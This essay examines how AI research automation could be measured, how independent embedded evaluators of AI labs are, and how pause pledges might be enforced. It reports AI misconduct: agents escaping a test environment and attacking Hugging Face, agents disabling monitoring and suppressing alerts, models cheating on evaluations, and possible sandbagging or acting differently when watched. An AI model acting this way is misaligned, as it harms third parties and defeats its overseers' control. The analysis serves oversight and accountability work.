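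An index of automation also depends on which tasks it includes and how it weights them, such as whether fixing a bug counts as much as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI has drawn up its own list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch describes the list as a first attempt and asks for corrections.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog makes a deeper objection, that the share of work done by AI ignores how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, then gives AI agents another 50 minor analyses that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now does a third of the tasks, although the people are doing as much as before and the research may be hardly any faster.

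### How one company can look near and far from a trigger

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 five days after it published the index. In the model's system card, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration. A reader might conclude from the index alone that Anthropic was close to automating its research, or from the system card alone that it had a long way to go.

Claude's share of Anthropic's research leadership rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. If a pledge required a pause once AI led half of a company's research, Anthropic would reach that trigger around February 2027 at the same rate. If the pledge instead required a pause once the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic would not have reached the trigger by its own finding, and the index could not measure how close it was.

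Both figures can be correct. We can assume, very roughly, that a share of the work takes the same share of researchers' time. If the 26% that Claude now leads took people no time and nothing else changed, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double.

But Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64% of the work. If its help made that part 60% faster, that part would take 40% of the time the whole originally took. Adding the unchanged last 10% brings the total to half the original time, so research would be twice as fast. Whether Anthropic is near a doubling therefore depends heavily on how much faster people work with Claude, which the share of work it contributes to doesn't measure.

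Faster researchers may not produce faster AI progress either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could limit the acceleration. So Anthropic could automate much more of its research and still truthfully report that its pace of progress had not doubled.

A company that could choose between these measures after seeing the results could nearly always find one that let it continue. METR's review also gives a reason not to treat a company's reassuring finding as final, because METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed a threshold.

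### Measuring the pace of progress

Outsiders can measure the overall pace of AI progress without asking developers for records. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI had doubled the pace of progress for long, the score should have started rising faster.

This is decent evidence against a large, sustained acceleration so far, but the index would be slow to reveal a new one. The best score currently rises by 3.5 points in three months and would rise by 7 if the pace doubled. That 3.5-point difference is smaller than the 90% confidence interval for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spans 4.7 points. Outsiders might need several quarters to be confident that the pace had doubled.

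Outsiders can also test only the models they have access to. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. An acceleration inside a company might therefore show up in public scores only after it had compounded for months.

Developers can measure their unreleased models sooner, but the result depends on how they analyse the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the acceleration as 1.86 times or 4.28 times, depending on the breakpoint, the assumed date when the old trend ends and the new one begins. A trigger set at a doubling would be met only with the breakpoint that gives 4.28.

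The analysis also suggests that the jump might be temporary, because the model may simply be larger than its predecessors. Anthropic may also have optimised more for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods reach last year's score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. This measure partly avoids the problem of model size, because a company could not raise its efficiency figure just by training a bigger model. But calculating it requires comparing models trained or run with different amounts of computing power, and the company usually holds those results.

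### Task length and controlled trials

METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR can estimate it by testing the model, without seeing how the developer does its research.

The measure is now reaching its limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. It adds that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside companies. That seems right, although it is convenient for a company to say that only companies have the important data.

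Cheating by models also makes their time horizons hard to measure. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 60 of 100 tasks of a certain length, but cheats on 20 of those 60 by finding the answers. It scores 60% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the tester discards them. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the horizon would be above, below or exactly at this length, respectively.

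OpenAI has also used task length to describe its progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, but a trigger would have to specify whether a task counts as automated when a person had to intervene.

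Controlled trials measure more directly whether AI helps. Chan and colleagues propose giving comparable research tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. If AI alone did better than people with AI, that would suggest the company could automate the work.

Trials can also correct people's impressions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools from that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to base a trigger on staff surveys.

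However, skilled participants are expensive, and differences between groups of participants make trials hard to compare over time. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since AI does better alone on clear tasks that it can split up, while people add more on long, ambiguous ones. Trials may also become harder to run as AI improves, because researchers may refuse to do their most important work without it.

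| Measure | What it records | Who holds the data | How a developer could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Amount of code | The developer | Change how much code AI writes, or how the company credits it |
| Share of research led by AI | Who does which tasks | The developer | Choose the records, task weights or rating model |
| Acceleration of overall progress | Results over time | Outsiders for public models; the developer for internal ones | Choose the tests or breakpoint, or delay a release |
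| Length of task completed | What a model can do alone | Whoever runs the test | Train on similar tasks, or limit the tester's access |
| Controlled trials | The difference AI makes on chosen tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Choose the participants or tasks |

### Giving outsiders the records

Developers hold most of the useful data, so several proposals would require them to share it. Chan and colleagues list fourteen metrics, including the number of human researchers, the actions AI may take without approval, and the share of computing power that goes to each kind of research. They recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses.

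Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Accountants already know how to check spending figures, so a company would find them harder to manipulate than a survey. But the share could also rise because chips became more expensive, so it is only a rough sign of automation.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that it is unclear what value of such metrics would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on productivity and AI use, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

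Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make regular disclosure compulsory. The group set out a detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August, before the October framework that DiMolfetta reported. The plan would require developers to file confidential reports with the government every quarter, and to report any material change in automation between filings within four business days of discovering it. ARI modelled this on the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

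The plan covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

ARI wants the reports to rely on measures an auditor can check, especially the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous work in each of four categories. Developers could include their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement. They would also report how much of the AI's autonomous output people had examined.

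A developer might try to make autonomous work look supervised by having an employee click "approve" thousands of times a day. ARI anticipates this and tests for meaningful oversight by asking whether AI produces work slowly enough for a supervisor to assess it properly, and whether the supervisor has the information to do so.

The plan would penalise knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. This sensibly removes one reason to hide bad news, but a pause rule would partly restore it, because a truthful figure could then lead to a pause.

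ARI does want some figures to trigger a halt, so each developer's framework would have to set thresholds for automated research and conditions for stopping development or deployment. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and check that developers met them. The plan leaves the threshold for research automation to be worked out later, which is understandable because nobody has reliable data yet.

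### A measure that could settle the dispute

The dispute is unlikely to end while a developer can choose the measure, baseline or sample after seeing the results. The parties would have to agree on a measure before anyone knew the result, and an outsider would have to calculate it from records the developer could not select.

Computing efficiency is a reasonable candidate for what an outsider could measure. Anthropic credited better algorithms with a 2.8-fold yearly gain. At that rate, a result that needs 100 units of computing power at the start of a quarter needs about 77 at the end. At double the pace, it needs about 60. An assessor could look for that difference, using a test the developer had not seen and a method fixed in the contract or law. The rules would also have to cover cheating and specify how many quarters of data the assessor needs.

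The developer could still mislead the assessor by leaving out its best runs. Computers should therefore log every training run and research job automatically and immediately send a copy to outside storage. The assessor could then choose a random sample of these records to inspect, and check that the total computing time matched the company's chips and cloud bills, since a hidden project would leave some computing time unaccounted for.

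Much of this information probably exists already. Mint reports that Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checks all of their actions before they happen. The monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. By contrast, Anthropic's published figures on how it divides computing power between safety and other research come from a single week in July. An outsider would need figures for the other weeks to know whether that week was typical.

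An efficiency measure would not show whether AI caused the faster progress. Anthropic's policy requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress. Testing that means estimating how fast the company would have moved without automation, which no log can record. A rule could instead drop this requirement and impose a short pause whenever efficiency improved twice as fast as the baseline, while an assessor investigated the cause. Some pauses would prove unnecessary, for instance when the speedup came from a human researcher's excellent idea.

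The share of research led by AI would still be useful as an earlier warning, because it might rise well before progress accelerated. A pledge could therefore require more frequent checks, rather than a pause, once that share passed an agreed level.

Any fixed test will eventually become too easy. According to Anthropic, CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published research, went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The agreement would need a rule for replacing the test that prevents the developer from choosing an easier comparison just before reaching the trigger. The rule might require running the old and new versions together for two quarters.

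Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have, and to let them monitor metrics such as the automation index. The evaluators could start recording a baseline now, before any law or contract defines the trigger for a pause.

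## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they judge?

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to let several in. Some of them take no money from the companies they examine. But the companies chose them and control much of what they can see, so today's evaluators are only partly independent.

An evaluator whose finding could force a pause would need pay that does not depend on what it finds, and access that the company cannot narrow when it expects an unfavorable result. It would also need freedom to publish, because a finding puts little pressure on the company if no one else has read it. Employees would have to be able to talk to the evaluator without risking their jobs, since they know which records are worth asking for. A company that controls any one of these conditions can often undermine the evaluation without controlling the others. For example,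 even an unpaid evaluator will miss an acceleration in research if it never sees the research logs.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Neither gave much detail. In a post that month, quoted by CNBC (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

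Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for this work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory they assess, so Accenture, which plainly has such business with Anthropic, was an odd choice.

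Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic apparently compromised, since it says it cannot veto METR's findings.

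OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the agreements' main terms with those of METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
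| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
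| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI responded that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It has, however, agreed with Transluce to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

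Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but finds that the programme falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may still do useful work, but it will mainly be helping OpenAI's staff improve their models, and an evaluator that does this will eventually have to judge its own advice.

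OpenAI's programme has a more basic gap for a pause at automated research. None of the four assignments covers the share of OpenAI's research that AI now does. Even if all four evaluators were fully independent, nobody outside OpenAI would be checking whether its models had reached the self-improvement threshold. METR has at least examined that question at Anthropic.

### Who pays the evaluators

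METR comes closest to having income that does not depend on its findings. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and CNBC reports that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That gives it enough money from other sources to risk displeasing an AI company.

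But METR does receive free access to models and the computing power to run them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's own disclosure that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and it has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Disclosure lets readers take a bias into account, but it doesn't remove the bias.

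METR could therefore lose its access over an unfavourable finding, even though it has no fee to lose. One case suggests that this needn't happen. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that the argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any outside evaluator.

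This is encouraging, but METR's criticism couldn't stop Anthropic from doing anything. A company that welcomes tough criticism might still resist an evaluator whose verdict would halt its training runs.

The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so the six at Anthropic are about one in eight of its staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess.

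A well-known evaluator such as METR has some leverage, because a company that dropped it would struggle to find an equally trusted replacement. Most evaluators have less leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### Time, records and the right to ask for more

SecureBio's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports him. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test the model's biological capabilities before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that, even though OpenAI takes biological dangers seriously.

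The Hugging Face investigation was rushed too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators, two of them from METR, initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An assessor deciding whether research had doubled in speed could easily face even more records.

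Embedding evaluators should help with time, but it does not determine what they are allowed to see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone measuring automation, since Anthropic built its own index partly from such messages.

Limits that look reasonable can also matter. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR, presumably because it is among the company's most valuable secrets. An assessor could still measure whether training had become twice as efficient. But if the assessor could not examine the design change that produced the gain, it would have more trouble judging whether AI was the cause.

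Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. These protections are useful, and they burden OpenAI only if it wants to refuse a request and the refusal would look bad. But they work slowly, and a dispute about records could take up most of a six-week assessment.

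### What evaluators may publish

When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, as it did in November, METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material, so readers can at least learn that the two disagree.

Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, stop OpenAI from requesting redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers would not know whether the missing information was evidence of an acceleration or a misunderstanding.

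Transluce's agreement contains the most troublesome restriction. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If the same restriction covered tests for a pause trigger, the evaluator could not tell the public that an unreleased model had met the trigger, and unreleased models are the most likely to meet it first.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so at least some people with power over the company will see them. A pause contract could go further by letting a company redact the evidence but not delay or suppress the verdict on whether it has passed its trigger for pausing. This would do little commercial harm, because the verdict alone reveals hardly anything a rival could use.

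### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated OpenAI's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI disputed the employees' account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

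Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. That makes his account more plausible, but it also means he handled a great deal of sensitive information. Outsiders have not seen the evidence that would settle the matter. The two accounts could both be true, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful without permission has probably also broken a confidentiality rule.

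If so, the rule is part of the problem. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who noticed that AI was doing most of a team's research might reasonably keep quiet.

OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors do little to reassure such a person. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but someone with bad news about a manager is unlikely to want the company to arrange the meeting. METR's October proposal calls for private interviews with staff.

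Existing whistleblower protections do not clearly cover employees who talk to an evaluator. An OpenAI policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to make disclosures to government agencies, but an evaluator isn't a government agency. California's SB 53 does not clearly protect employees who talk to an evaluator either. A simple amendment could extend the law's protection to disclosures made to any evaluator the company has let in, so that talking to METR would be at least as safe as writing to the Attorney General.

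### Honest evaluators with weak tests

Even an independent evaluator's tests can be inaccurate, and evaluators acknowledge that their tests can predict little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that reveal much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described "a mess" in which each step from a single model to a larger system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation.

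Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to assess how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. For research automation, the worry is that a model would deliberately do badly on research tasks. An assessor could partly guard against this by looking at work the model had already done for the company.

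Mallen thinks the tests have some value. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Evaluators can support some conclusions better than others, and conclusions about the speed of AI research are currently among the harder ones to support. When evidence is as ambiguous as the evidence METR has from Anthropic, an evaluator can easily prefer, perhaps without noticing, the interpretation that keeps everyone on good terms.

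### What happens when clients pay their auditors

Financial auditors have long faced this conflict, because companies normally choose and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison with Accenture's two roles at Anthropic is uncomfortable, though nobody has accused Accenture of ignoring anything.

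One failure doesn't show how common the bias is, but *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a more systematic test. The researchers gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the others imagined working for someone else. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules. Nobody had paid them to reach that answer, so the bias was probably unconscious. Assessors of research automation will mostly face ambiguous cases too.

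Evidence from real audits is more mixed. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between the consulting fees auditors earned from struggling companies and their willingness to warn that those companies might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the money. An AI evaluator also has a reputation to protect. But investors often discover that accounts were wrong and sue, whereas an evaluator that wrongly cleared a company of automating its research might never be found out.

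The best evidence comes from a study of pollution auditing in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

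The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the others with the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then made unannounced visits to remeasure some of the same emissions. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

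Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter. The true figure was 59%, and many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, which is good evidence that they already knew how to measure emissions and that the old system had corrupted their results. The plants then cut their pollution too, presumably because truthful reports exposed them to penalties.

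The researchers changed several things together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. The same reforms may also work less well for AI, because a technician can take a second reading at a chimney, but no comparable instrument measures research speed. Inspectors could instead give a second evaluator the same records and compare the two conclusions, as long as the company could not influence both.

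### Pooled fees, random assignment, public money and licences

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would then no longer fear that one harsh report could end a profitable relationship. Companies could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund together, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

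Random assignment also removes the reward for leniency, because a friendly report would not win the evaluator more work. But it is difficult to do when so few evaluators qualify. Suppose there are five developers and ten capable evaluators, and each evaluator has a conflict of interest with two developers. If the conflicts are spread evenly, each developer has six eligible evaluators, which is enough for a random draw. But if only three evaluators can do the work, conflicts might leave a developer with one candidate or none, too few for a draw.

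A developer would also reasonably worry about giving a randomly chosen stranger access to its most valuable secrets. OpenAI currently screens Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could keep the right to reject someone on those grounds, but it would have to explain its reasons to whoever runs the draw.

Publicly funded evaluators would depend on politicians instead of the companies. An administration that wanted faster AI development could cut the funding of an evaluator that kept finding reasons to slow down. Multi-year funding would help protect evaluators, as would a law letting them publish without permission from a minister or cabinet secretary.

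Licensing lets a public body exclude incompetent or conflicted evaluators and withdraw the licence of one that approves everything. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators could depend so heavily on laboratories for revenue that they "start rubber-stamping stuff". But Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor when it approved Enron's accounts. If the developer still chooses and pays an evaluator from the licensed list, evaluators on that list will compete to please developers.

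| Remedy | What it would improve | Present use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The evaluator no longer needs a particular company's money | None of the embedded arrangements; Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term |
| Random assignment | A lenient report wins no extra work | None |
| Public funding | The companies do not control the budget | None of the embedded arrangements |
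| Licensing | A public body can exclude bad evaluators | California's coming rules for auditors and verifiers; proposed in the FRONTIER Act |

Present arrangements rely on charitable funding, disclosure and voluntary restraint by the companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, gives Anthropic's criteria for independence, which include owning no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. METR appears to meet these criteria, but Accenture evidently does not, because it receives money from Anthropic. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from using an assessment to seek a job at the company.

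Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate any assessor who works with a single company, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation weakens friendships, but a new team needs time to understand how a laboratory keeps its records. In a field this small, it may be better to keep the evaluator and have a second one recheck a random sample of its work, which was one of the more promising features of the Gujarat experiment.

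None of these remedies would stop a company from withholding records. A pause pledge could therefore treat a refused request for records as a finding that the company had passed the trigger, unless an arbitrator accepted the company's reason for refusing, such as protecting a trade secret.

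## Are the rules enforced, and will they last?

An evaluator's finding doesn't bind a company unless some authority acts on it, and American authorities have only begun to act. On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The case is about break-ins and has little to do with automated research. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a state trying to enforce a pause pledge might well make a similar accusation.

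### California's suit against OpenAI

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was testing, and that it ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had already escaped.

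The state describes the attack as one of many incidents. OpenAI told the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It cites the company's own discovery that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This last allegation matters because automated research would rely on agents of this kind.

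California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its second is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation. That penalty would apply separately to each of the complaint's two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its business.

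OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He has a point about other companies, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations. Bonta said in September that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). But other companies' lapses would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

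The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with requests for evidence. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September and says OpenAI has since produced only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and has refused to give details of every incident it knows about. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. A company can have good reasons to resist a broad subpoena, for instance if the records describe security weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

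The dispute still suggests that a pause pledge would be hard to enforce this way. After the July attack, investigators had the victim's own records and an outside report on what the agents did. If a company's research had quietly doubled in speed, they would have little besides the company's own files. The lawsuit should help in this case, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

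### Why California did not sue directly under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law.

The best-documented reason for the choice comes from Politico, not Bonta. Politico reported that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

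It does not fully explain the choice, because the duty to follow a published framework applies even if no one is hurt. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies were in the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, the state could presumably have sued over them directly. OpenAI may have left them out of that framework, as it did with its duty to halt at the Critical level.

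The remedies may also have influenced Bonta. SB 53 provides for fines, while the older law lets a judge order a company to change what it does. A state that mainly wanted safer testing would have good reason to prefer the older law.

California's older Unfair Competition Law could also strengthen SB 53. If a company passes the trigger in its published framework and keeps training, the state could argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to order the pause. The company would reply that legislators chose a fine as the only remedy, and it is hard to say which side would win. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, notes that AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data, has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law too.

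In August, OpenAI asked legislators to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident concerns conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise confidential information. That would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a speedup in AI research that involved no such breach.

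### When a broken promise is deceptive

The adherence duty does not cover promises a company makes outside its framework, as OpenAI did in its blog post on self-improvement, but deception law can apply to them.

California's law has been used against this kind of corporate statement before. In the 1990s, Nike answered critics of its overseas factories with press releases and letters saying it treated workers well. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that the statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that the free speech guarantee did not automatically protect the statements, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

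A pause pledge is harder to challenge as deceptive than OpenAI's alleged statements about monitoring and secure test environments, because it describes what a company will do later rather than what it is doing at the time. The state would have to show that the company never intended to pause, or that it continued to advertise the pledge after deciding not to honor it.

Suppose a company's managers decide in March that they won't honour their pause pledge, but leave it on the website until June. For those three months, they are misleading readers about the company's intentions, and internal messages could prove it. If they instead delete the pledge in March and explain why, the state has a very weak case.

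Deception law therefore has the same gap as SB 53, but it would make it risky for a company to hide that it had dropped its pledge. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its pause pledge, so it would face much less legal risk than a company that did the same in secret.

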